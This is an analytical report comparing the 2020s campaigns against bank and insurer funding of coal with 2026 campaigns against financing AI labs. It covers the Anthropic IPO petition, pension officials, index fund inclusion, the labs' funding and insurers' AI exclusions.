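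The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, argues that banks should judge customers by measurable financial risk because they have a "government-granted charter and market power". The OCC adds that the restrictions may have fallen hardest on smaller businesses, while exceptions protected lucrative clients. Green and Vallee likewise found that small coal companies lost the most bank finance. A law-abiding small miner that pays its debts has a fair complaint if it loses its bank because of a demonstration while a global mining group keeps its credit line.

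The consumer group Public Citizen replies that reputation is a real risk even when nobody can measure it, and quotes a former Federal Reserve governor who told bank supervisors to look for losses that have not yet emerged. Wells Fargo's experience weakens this reply a little, since the personal accounts that pipeline opponents reported closing were tiny compared with the bank's assets. Others object that the government contributed to the problem. Winston & Strawn's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* (2025) notes that the OCC's preliminary findings left out regulators' pressure on banks to avoid some industries. JPMorgan Chase also blamed years of second-guessing by regulators for a "culture of caution", according to Bloomberg's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator*.

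### The end of the net-zero alliances

The insurers' alliance collapsed first. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, founded in 2021, committed its members to bringing the emissions of the clients they insured to net zero by 2050. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May more than 20 Republican attorneys general wrote to the members, and AXA, Allianz and many others left within weeks. A looser UN forum replaced the alliance in 2024, but the insurers kept their coal policies.

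The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to Terra Daily. After Trump won the November 2024 election, the six largest American banks left within about a month of each other, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed. The alliance gave members more flexibility in its climate guidance in April 2025, as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reported, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The alliance suspended its work in August and closed on October 3, after a vote of its members. Banks can still use its guidance. The equivalent group for asset managers had suspended its activities in January, shortly after BlackRock left, according to ESG Dive.

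The closure probably had little direct effect on lending, since Sastry and colleagues had found that banks with such pledges cut their lending no more than other banks did. But it removed a public promise that campaigners and shareholders could hold a bank to.

### The repealed coal and Arctic exclusions

Exclusion policies are more specific than net-zero pledges, so dropping an exclusion policy could matter more. In October 2025 JPMorgan Chase replaced its bans on coal and Arctic projects with case-by-case assessments. Goldman Sachs has done the same, according to Rainforest Action Network, although it was not one of the nine banks that the OCC investigated. Rainforest Action Network says 12 of the 15 North American banks in the 2026 ranking have no meaningful fossil fuel commitments.

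Under a case-by-case policy, JPMorgan Chase can reject every coal mine that applies for financing or accept them all. Outsiders cannot tell which it is doing until a deal appears in a database, and campaigners can no longer accuse the bank of breaking its own rule.

But the old policy was narrow. It never covered general loans to companies that drill in the Arctic. ShareAction's *JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2026) cites an estimate by Reclaim Finance that the bank provided $18.6 billion to companies developing new Arctic projects between 2016 and 2020. The bank's yearly financing of coal companies rose from $1.5 billion in 2022 to $1.7 billion in 2024, while the policy was still in force. Green and Vallee found that the policy had almost no effect on borrowing by the bank's coal clients, so probably few of them were waiting for it to end.

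Citi's policy matters more, because its clients showed some of the largest falls in borrowing in Green and Vallee's study. According to ShareAction, in April 2026 Citi still planned to end its coal power financing by 2030 in rich countries and by 2040 elsewhere, and it still ruled out project finance for new coal plants. Morgan Stanley also kept its main restrictions on coal and Arctic projects, with exceptions. On November 18, 2026, the conservative group Consumers' Research publicised its request that the OCC investigate Citi, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America over their climate commitments, as the partisan site Freedom Bunker reported.

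### Politics, energy prices or weak commitments

The order of events helps to separate the possible causes:

| Period | Politics | Energy prices | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First full year of the Texas law | Prices soar after Russia invades Ukraine | 46 financial institutions tighten coal policies |
| 2023–2024 | Florida and other states pass fair-access laws | Prices fall back | Many large US banks replace industry bans with extra reviews |
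| December 2024–January 2025 | Trump has won the election | No comparable shock | Six US banks leave the alliance |
| August–October 2025 | Debanking order and OCC review | No comparable shock | JPMorgan Chase drops its exclusions and the alliance closes |
| From February 2026 | OCC rule and final report | Prices soar during the Iran war | Citi and Morgan Stanley still have exclusions in April |

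High energy prices do not explain the retreat well. When prices rose in 2022, financial firms tightened their coal policies, and bank financing for fossil fuels fell that year and the next. The Iran war began after the alliance had closed and JPMorgan Chase had dropped its exclusions. The wars in Ukraine and Iran both strengthened the energy security argument for oil and gas, which may have helped banks defend the change, but that is hard to test.

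Politics fits the timing much better. According to the OCC, state fair-access laws such as Florida's prompted many banks to replace bans on whole industries with a "heightened" risk category in 2023 and 2024. These laws forbid banks to refuse customers over factors such as political opinions or climate standards, and Tennessee and Idaho have them too, according to Mondaq's *Federal And State Efforts Intensify Focus On 'Debanking'*. Money is a less likely motive, because coal was such a small part of American banks' business that a bank could gain little by dropping its coal exclusion, beyond the hope of some goodwill from its regulator.

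Weak commitments probably made the retreat easier without causing it. JPMorgan Chase's fossil fuel financing had already grown by more than a quarter in 2024, with the exclusions in place, and it grew less than half as fast in 2025. A policy that is easy for a bank to adopt is also easy to abandon, and too few shareholders voted against Jamie Dimon in 2026 to put much pressure on the bank. Citi and Morgan Stanley faced the same politicians and kept their exclusions at least until spring 2026, so banks still had some choice.

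### European and Japanese banks

If American politics drove the retreat, banks with less to fear from Texas or Washington should have retreated less. A bank that sells few services to Texas cities, for example, has little to lose from the state's blacklist. The behavior of European banks partly supports this explanation. BNP Paribas, which was on Texas's first blacklist, cut its fossil fuel financing sharply in 2025, and both it and Crédit Agricole kept their restrictions on companies developing new oil and gas fields.

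UBS left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in August 2025 but still cut its fossil fuel financing that year, while financing rose by 28% at Standard Chartered, 20% at Deutsche Bank and 16% at HSBC. Leaving the alliance is therefore a poor guide to what a bank finances. HSBC also weakened its 2030 targets, so some of the retreat happened outside the United States.

Japanese banks followed the Americans more closely. Several left the alliance in early 2025, and that year fossil fuel financing rose by 21% at MUFG and 13% at Mizuho. Both banks finance American companies heavily, which gave them a commercial reason to avoid a quarrel with American officials. But politics only partly explains their retreat, because shareholder support for climate resolutions had also fallen in Japan, and the American gas terminals were attractive business for any bank.

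## Campaigns against the banks and investors behind AI companies in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, activists tried the climate groups' method on Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. They petitioned banks not to arrange the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and investors not to buy. On November 18 Anthropic raised about $81 billion, more than any company before it, and the shares rose 17% the next day. Most other AI protesters pressed the AI companies or governments directly. Lenders probably had more to fear from local opponents of data centres than from the petition.

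### The petition and the protests

Stop Funding Billionaires, a coalition of unions, student groups and community organisations, led the campaign. Its Action Network petition, *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts*, called for a boycott of the Anthropic offering, a pause in all investment in AI and data centres, and a pledge not to bail out AI companies with taxpayers' or retirement money. The sponsors addressed it to the heads of JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, other bankers working on the offering, asset managers, and public officials such as Thomas DiNapoli, who runs New York State's pension fund.

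Several of the people involved had worked on climate finance:

- Americans for Financial Reform, a sponsor, joined Stop the Money Pipeline in 2025 in pressing state pension funds and Vanguard to vote against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla.
- The American Association of University Professors, another sponsor, had asked TIAA, which manages many professors' pensions, to sell its coal, oil and gas holdings, according to AAUP.
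- New York Communities for Change, an anti-poverty group that joined the protests, had a member among the activists who pressed DiNapoli to sell the state's fossil fuel holdings in 2019, as Common Dreams (2019) reported.

The demand for a pause in all AI investment went much further than anything climate groups had won from banks. Banks could define a coal company by its revenue from coal, but many companies now use AI, so a bank would first have to decide which of them counted as AI companies.

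On November 9 and 10, the coalition protested outside Anthropic's offices in New York and San Francisco. Infobae reported that the coalition's organiser, Jonathan Westin, said police had arrested five people in New York, including him. By then investors had already ordered several times as many shares as Anthropic was offering. As with the Dakota Access Pipeline, most of the pressure came after the banks had agreed to take part.

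On November 19, the first day of trading, a few dozen people protested near the Nasdaq exchange in Times Square, and police arrested four, according to Mother Jones' *This is familiar territory* (2026). About a hundred others gathered at Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to Digital Journal's *We don't want to die* (2026), but they were protesting the race to build more powerful AI.

### The comptroller's request for a delay

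The most prominent request came from Mark Levine, the comptroller of New York City, whose pension funds held about $330 billion. In mid-October he asked Anthropic to delay its initial public offering until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Levine argued that the company should be equally careful about when it sold shares.

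Levine had little to bargain with. The city's funds had only about $7 million invested in Anthropic, or roughly $2 in every $100,000. They track the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American companies, so a spokesperson said they would "automatically" become Anthropic shareholders when it joined the index, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. An official who expects to own the shares anyway cannot credibly threaten a boycott. But pension trustees could still avoid buying the shares, because they choose which index to follow and can tell a fund manager to leave a company out. By 2019, for example, the city had decided to sell its pension funds' fossil fuel holdings.

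Earlier in 2026 Levine, DiNapoli and the head of CalPERS, California's public employees' pension fund, had asked the rocket company SpaceX to make changes before its own offering. According to the New York City Comptroller, they wanted a majority of independent directors on the board, and either equal votes for all shares or an end date for shares with extra votes. A company could accept one of those requests and still list on time, but Levine's request to Anthropic left less room for compromise.

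It is also unclear whether a delay would have made Anthropic safer. Shaunna Thomas of the campaign group Guardrails Action argued that a public benefit corporation, which must weigh social goals as well as profit, still faces pressure to deliver profits. Amodei said the money put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing. A listed company also has to publish accounts and hold annual meetings, and some climate-minded investors wanted Glencore, which is listed, to keep its coal for that reason.

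### What Anthropic raised

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. This is where the money came from, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) and, for the extra shares, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026):

| Sale | Amount |
|---|---|
| New shares sold to the public | $79.4 billion |
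| Shares sold by existing owners, who kept the proceeds | $2.0 billion |
| Extra shares sold afterwards under an option held by the banks | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia | $26.0 billion |

Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day of trading, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion. The value was $1.75 trillion including shares that employees and others have a right to receive, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The Nasdaq composite index fell 2.3% that day.

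Investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic offered, according to an analyst quoted in The National. If investors with 80% of those orders had joined the boycott, the remaining orders would still have exceeded the supply. Real demand was smaller, because investors often order more than they want when they expect to get only part of their order. But even if it was only three times the supply, investors with more than two-thirds of that demand would have had to join a boycott to leave shares unsold. Around half of the institutions that applied got no shares, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), so other buyers were available to replace those who boycotted.

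A smaller boycott might have lowered the share price. At $70, the bottom of the first range, the new shares would have brought in about $67 billion, or $12.4 billion less than they did. But the offering and the private sale left Anthropic with about $230 billion in cash, which implies it would have had roughly $125 billion without them. Even the delay Levine wanted would probably not have forced Anthropic to cut back soon.

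The banks had good reason to ignore the petition. Nearly two dozen of them shared about $550 million in fees for working on the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each earned more than $110 million. By comparison, the biggest Wall Street banks probably earned no more than $320 million from all coal companies in 2025. A bank that withdrew because of the protests would also have risked federal regulators accusing it of debanking.

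### Whether index funds had to buy the shares

The campaign's main financial argument was that workers would end up owning Anthropic shares whether they wanted to or not. Many pension and retirement plans hold index funds, which cannot choose which companies they invest in. Elizabeth Parisian, a campaign leader who also works for the professors' association, said that index providers had changed their rules and that workers would own the shares within weeks of the offering.

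She was right about some indexes and wrong about the most important one:

| Index | Rule for a large new company | Earliest entry for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broad US market indexes | Some admit it after five trading days | Within weeks |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 days, if it ranks among the 40 largest | December 21, 2026 |
| S&P 500 | 12 months of trading, and profits in the latest quarter and over the last four | Late 2027 |

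Infobae describes the rules and reports that the S&P 500 is the index most used in retirement plans. The index's provider decided in June not to shorten the 12-month wait. But Morningstar's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reported that Nasdaq used its fast-track rule for Anthropic.

Each saver's stake is small at first. Only 5% to 7% of Anthropic's shares were available to the public, so Vanguard estimated that the company would start at 0.05% to 0.15% of its fund for the whole US market. A worker with $100,000 in that fund would own $50 to $150 of Anthropic, and would lose $25 to $75 if the share price halved. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 hold more than $800 billion and would buy roughly $6 billion of the shares, according to market estimates in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). That is about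 $750 for every $100,000 invested.

These sums could grow as founders, employees and early investors become free to sell. On Vanguard's figures, Anthropic would make up 1% to 2% of the fund if every share were available and prices stayed the same. The campaign also warned that insiders would cash out while slower index funds took the losses. This had not happened on a large scale by the time of the offering, in which existing owners sold only $2 billion of shares, but it could happen when the restrictions on other holders expire. SpaceX's case gives the warning some support, as its shares fell by almost 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100 in July, according to cash.ch's *Anthropic rückt in Nasdaq 100 auf*.

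The index funds buy existing shares, so their purchases do not fund Anthropic directly. Investors may have paid more for the new shares because they expected index funds to buy later, which would have helped Anthropic. Even so, $6 billion is small next to the orders Anthropic received.

### Who wants what

The people who protested against AI companies in 2026 had quite different aims:

| Who | Main concern | Demand | Addressed to |
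|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Funding Billionaires | Retirement savings, a bubble and a bailout | Boycott the offering and pause AI investment | Banks, asset managers, pension officials |
| Guardrails Action | Jobs, children's safety and public control | Regulate AI companies and make them pay for harm | Political leaders |
| Tax the Greedy Billionaires | Concentrated wealth and its political influence | A wealth tax | Congress |
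| Stop the AI Race | Loss of control over AI | A pause if all major labs join | Heads of AI labs |
| Local opponents of data centres | Use of electricity, gas and water | Block or limit construction | Local and state governments |

Only the first of these groups asked financiers to refuse funding. Its case relied largely on memories of the 2008 financial crisis. Jose Gonzalez of New York Communities for Change, who worked with people losing their homes that year, told Mother Jones that he saw AI spending as another bubble. Climate campaigners had to persuade pension funds that avoiding coal would cost them little, whereas the bubble argument implies that avoiding Anthropic will save them money. That fits more easily with a pension fund's duty to its members. But the argument weakens if the shares rise, and it gives investors no reason to avoid a dangerous but profitable company.

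Tax the Greedy Billionaires wanted to tax the new fortunes and said the AI industry had spent about $79 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Public Warning*. The petition's three demands do not cover military use of AI.

People who fear that humans will lose control of AI have mostly protested against the labs themselves. In September 2025, three activists held hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). One of them, Michaël Trazzi, later organised the Stop the AI Race marches. About 400 people joined the San Francisco march on July 11, 2026, according to Financial Express (2026), several times as many as attended the Times Square protest against the offering. PauseAI, another protest group, also mainly addresses governments and labs.

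This choice of target makes sense if the danger comes from a race between labs. If a boycott had cut off Anthropic's funding, OpenAI and Google could have continued without it. Trazzi's group asks each lab to pause only if the others do, which removes that problem but requires all of them to agree. The petition's call for a pause in all AI investment would also cover the rivals, but the protests concentrated on one company. At the San Francisco protest on November 19, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over AI risks, asked instead for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

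### Lenders to data centres

Opposition to data centres is much broader than opposition to the offering. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) cites polling for the news site Heatmap in which Americans were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre in their community. A year later, 75% were against it and 15% in favour. New York State imposed a one-year pause on data centre development, and more than 500 municipalities have blocked or restricted construction.

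The six largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citi, all finance data centres on a large scale. Crosman (2026), in *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash*, found that community opposition was making them rethink how they manage risk but was not slowing them down. This falls well short of an exclusion policy, because a bank can, for example, refuse to pay out a loan until the developer has its permits, and still finance as many data centres as before.

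Local opposition can still hurt a lender in a way that a petition does not, by delaying the project it financed. Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion at 7% interest for a data centre, and the town stops construction for a year. The developer owes another $70 million in interest before it has any tenants, and the bank's loan becomes riskier. Similarly, the government's delay of the Dakota Access Pipeline cost the owners far more than account closures cost the banks.

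### Sustainable funds and shareholder votes

Funds that invest by environmental and social criteria sold their coal shares early, but many of them own a lot of technology shares. Ellmen writes that they bought the technology shares because the companies paid well, had good relations with their communities and had few climate problems. The funds' managers now have to weigh rising emissions, possible job losses and doubts about whether people can control AI.

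Some of these investors regard Anthropic as the ethical choice, whereas climate campaigners rarely faced investors who had bought coal shares on ethical grounds. In 2024 the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought $7.5 million of Anthropic's shares because they thought its mission fitted theirs. The news platform ImpactAlpha reported that the shares had risen about 50-fold by October 2026, which would make the stake worth about $375 million. Ellmen also notes that Anthropic refused a Pentagon request to remove limits that stopped its models from selecting targets autonomously.

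People who bought Anthropic shares in the offering cannot file shareholder resolutions until November 2027 at the earliest, because current SEC rules require even an investor with $25,000 of shares to hold them for a year first. By then the SEC may have abolished Rule 14a-8, which sets this requirement. The foundations might qualify sooner, if they have kept their shares and those shares carry votes. The seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of shares generally got no voting rights with them.

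## How the financing of AI labs compares with the financing of coal

AI companies are harder to cut off than they look, even though they need enormous sums and some lose a great deal of money, because most of their funding comes from shareholders and technology companies that want to invest. An investor who abandons one lab also helps its rivals. Insurers have already refused most cover for harm caused by AI, for their own financial reasons, and the labs have kept operating without it. Lenders and insurers have more power over individual data centres, which developers often build with borrowed money.

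### Who pays for each lab

Anthropic gets its money mainly from shareholders. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's share prospectus by the commentator thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion left before its November offering. The offering and a private sale of shares to technology companies added about $105 billion after fees. Observer reported that in the private sale, Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of shares, AMD bought $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron each bought $1 billion, and TSMC bought $500 million.

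Anthropic's customers nearly cover its running costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its net loss for the first half of the year was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but thezvi points out that most of it came from notes that convert into shares. The notes rose in value along with the company, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss.

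OpenAI spends its investors' money much faster. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). In the third quarter it took in about $10 billion in revenue and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion before the cost of paying staff in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Including that cost, the loss was $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

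Private investors have covered these losses so far. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. In November it raised another $15 billion, half of what it had first sought. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has invested about $65 billion in total and Nvidia $30 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. State money is also involved, since Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) lists MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, among the expected investors in the latest round.

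Google and Meta can pay for their AI models from their other businesses. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and Meta about $62 billion, mostly from advertising. Meta also uses outside investors' money for some of its data centres. In October 2025 it announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, would own 80% of its $27 billion Hyperion project in Louisiana, which Meta would rent.

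The Chinese lab DeepSeek started with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder. A Western bank's exclusion policy would have little effect on the lab, just as it has little effect on Chinese coal companies.

| Company | Main sources of money | Likely effect if Western investors and banks refused new money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shareholders, customers | Small at first, larger as its computing bills grow |
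| OpenAI | Private investors, customers | Severe after about two years |
| Google | Advertising and cloud profits | Very small |
| Meta | Advertising profits, some borrowing | Slower building of data centres |
| DeepSeek | A Chinese hedge fund, at least at first | Very small |

### How long the labs could last without new money

OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, enough to cover its expected losses for 2027 about two and a half times over. A coal mining company whose loan falls due next spring has much less time to find new funding. But OpenAI's spending has exceeded its forecasts. It originally expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, not $45 billion. Its accounts for 2025 showed a loss of about $38.5 billion, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). That loss is a poor guide to its need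 for money, because it burned only about $8 billion in cash that year.

Anthropic's need for money is further off. At the end of September it had committed to spend about $900 billion, almost all on computing, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. A year's revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $68 billion, nearly enough to cover the first year's commitments, though Anthropic has other costs.

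The remaining $830 billion will be harder to pay. If it fell due evenly over the following eight years, Anthropic would owe about $104 billion a year, 50% more than its current revenue, so it needs fast growth or a lot more outside money. Most of these bills are fixed, while customers pay by usage, so slow growth could lead Anthropic to default on its financing agreements, as it warned in the filing described in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

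The best argument that refusal could hurt the labs is that, if their growth stalled, they would need new money when investors were least willing to provide it. A campaign might then persuade the last few undecided investors to refuse, though it would probably not be the main cause of the labs' funding shortage. Similarly, banks in Europe and North America were most willing to give up coal when the industry was in decline.

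### The companies that supply both money and chips

A lab that lost its investors could look for others almost anywhere. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's offering and are also working on OpenAI's. Campaigners could reach both companies through these two banks. But many other banks worked on Anthropic's offering, so if the two leaders had refused, another large bank could have taken over. A long relationship with a bank also matters less for a company that publishes a 335-page prospectus than for a small miner asking a new bank for a loan.

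Labs would find it much harder to replace their suppliers of computing power. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and Google $114.5 billion by 2033, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. It has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If one of these companies refused to serve Anthropic, Anthropic might need months or years to find as many chips elsewhere.

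Amazon and Google have strong reasons not to refuse Anthropic, because each would lose a very large customer and damage its own investment. At the offering price, Amazon's 14.7% of Anthropic was worth about $159 billion and Google's 13.7% about $147 billion.

They also could not steer the company by voting, because their shares generally carry no votes. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon's shareholders could file a resolution asking Amazon to stop investing more in Anthropic, but Amazon could not outvote Anthropic's founders.

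Private companies are also hard to examine. OpenAI filed its plans for a share offering confidentially, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. A ranking of AI financiers like the one for fossil fuels would miss many private share sales, and the records of a loan to a data centre company don't have to identify the lab that will rent the building.

### What a bank or investor would give up

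American banks could drop coal without losing much revenue because they did little business with it, but AI is a growing business for them. A bank that refused the whole industry would give up data centre loans, securities underwriting and future offerings.

Warnings about danger have not deterred investors either. They ordered far more shares than Anthropic offered, even though the company wrote in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety might fall behind (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

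OpenAI sought $30 billion in its latest round at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but got $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, which shows that investors' enthusiasm has limits. Reports attributed the shortfall to its losses, not to fears about safety. According to Hindustan Times, some investors doubted whether Anthropic could keep growing as fast once customers had cheaper open-source tools. Campaigners may therefore persuade more investors by warning of a bubble than by warning of disaster.

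### Rival labs as substitutes

Power companies have cleaner substitutes for coal, but a business that stops using Anthropic's Claude will most likely switch to a model from OpenAI or Google.

Suppose three labs each spend $60 billion a year on developing models, and a boycott forces one of them to cut its spending to $30 billion. Its customers move to the other two, which use the extra income to spend another $24 billion between them. Total spending falls by only about 3%, from $180 billion to $174 billion. If the boycotted lab was more careful than its rivals, the boycott may have made the world less safe.

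When one coal mine loses its financing, other mines can make up the lost output, much as rival labs could take the place of one AI lab. But world demand for coal can fall as cleaner power replaces it. An AI campaign would have to cover all the leading labs at once to get the same benefit, and Google, Meta and the Chinese labs hardly need the lenders it could reach.

A campaign against a single lab could still be useful if it aimed to punish particular conduct, such as releasing a model without testing it. Rivals would see that careless labs pay more to raise money, but this would deter them only if they believed investors would treat them the same way.

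### What governments want

Western governments had started to restrict public money for coal plants abroad before most banks adopted exclusion policies. By contrast, the American and Chinese governments both want the AI industry to grow. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes American policy as "light-touch". A bank that refused AI companies might also face a debanking complaint.

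The support has limits. The Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and New York has paused data centre development for a year. Both measures were based on concerns about national security and local resources. A lender that cited similar concerns would be in a stronger position than one that objected to AI itself.

China actively encourages insurers to cover AI. In March 2026 four government agencies issued guidelines that named AI as a priority for specialised insurance and called for a national system of risk reserves. PICC, a state-controlled insurer that has no restrictions on coal, has begun to cover claims that AI-generated content infringes someone's rights.

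### How insurers have limited cover for AI

Insurers have restricted AI far faster than they restricted coal, and with little help from campaigners. In 2026 more than 60 American property and casualty insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Regulators approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to CSIS. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states.

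Many insurers have secured the right to use an exclusion but have not applied it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

The insurers' motive is uncertainty about losses. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk, and the technology failed three outright. One problem is that insurers cannot see how a client uses AI, so they cannot tell careful clients from careless ones. Another is that thousands of companies may use the same model. An insurer can spread the cost of a thousand warehouse fires that happen at a rate of one a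 year, but one fault in a shared model could produce a thousand claims in the same week.

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but the labs also have little cover. CSIS cites a report from October 2025 that OpenAI could insure emerging AI risks for up to about $300 million. At its 2026 rate of spending, OpenAI burns that much cash in about two and a half days. Specialist policies for other companies pay at most $25 million to $50 million. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, and that liability cover for its directors is becoming more expensive.

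*Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, in The National Law Review, quotes Anthropic telling investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity after a catastrophe. The head of Testudo, a specialist insurer, said the big labs would happily buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

So the labs have already had the experience that Insure Our Future wanted for new coal mines, and they have kept training models. They have done so in three ways:

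- They keep enough cash to pay claims themselves. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was little more than 1% of what it had in hand before its offering.
- They pass much of the risk to customers. OpenAI's standard contract limits what a business customer can claim to its fees for the previous 12 months, although OpenAI does protect customers against copyright claims.
- OpenAI and Anthropic have considered insuring themselves through captives.

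A lack of insurance may still hurt the labs through their customers. CSIS argues that many businesses treat an activity they cannot insure as forbidden, so exclusions for AI could slow its adoption and reduce the labs' revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same period of 2026. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because most older policies still cover AI by default and many businesses have not yet lost any cover.

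### Whether the law requires AI insurance

American coal mines must have liability insurance to operate. CSIS discusses compulsory liability insurance for AI developers only as a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants governments to copy the rules for nuclear power. He expects that insurers would inspect the labs before covering them, and that the labs would invest more in safety as a result.

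The effect of a law requiring insurance would depend on the amount, since even small insurers can meet a low minimum like the federal one for surface coal mines. If the law required $300 million of cover from each lab, OpenAI could probably comply at once. If it required $10 billion, no insurer or group of insurers now seems willing to sell that much, and the labs would have to stop operating unless the law let them use captives (insurers they own) or the government provided the cover.

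In 1957, when American insurers would not cover nuclear power plants at a price the utilities could pay, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which backed private insurance with public money. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI. This would remove much of the power insurers could have by refusing cover, though the government could demand safety measures in return for its backing.

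Refusing insurance can restrict trade when governments back the refusal, as it did with Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability cover. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off access to that cover for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Climate campaigners never had that much legal support, and AI campaigners have even less.

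| Condition | Coal companies | AI labs | A single data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside money | Most do | OpenAI does, Google does not | Often |
| Few suppliers, hard to replace | Yes, for small Western miners | Yes for computing, no for money | Many banks and funds |
| Refusing costs the supplier little | Yes, for American banks | No | No |
| Customers have a safer alternative | Yes, for thermal coal | Mostly rival labs | Other data centres |
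| Government accepts a smaller industry | In much of the West | No | Some states and towns do |
| Needs insurance to operate | Yes, by law in the United States | Not for most AI risks | Yes, if lenders insist |

### Data centres as the easier target

A data centre resembles a coal plant more closely than an AI lab does. A developer who borrows most of the cost of building one must meet the lenders' terms, which include having insurance. The site cannot be moved, and local opponents can delay its permits.

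Insurers want to cover data centres, which the broker Aon calls "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity". But the sites are so expensive that cover is scarce. Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's insurance brokerage, says there is too little capacity for every kind of risk that the AI boom is creating, but that this is changing.

An insurer's refusal matters more when cover is scarce. If all willing insurers together can offer $6 billion of cover for a data centre that needs $5 billion, and insurers providing $1.2 billion of it refuse, the project is $200 million short. The developer could still offer a higher premium, which might attract other insurers, or ask its lenders to accept less cover.

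Refusing to finance a data centre would stop only that building. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google and can move its work between them, so it could rent computing power at another site. Many refusals would raise the price of computing for everyone, including hospitals and universities, and would harm labs that rent data centres more than Google, which can build its own from profits. That might suit local campaigners who object to the buildings, but it would be a poorly targeted way to slow the most dangerous research.

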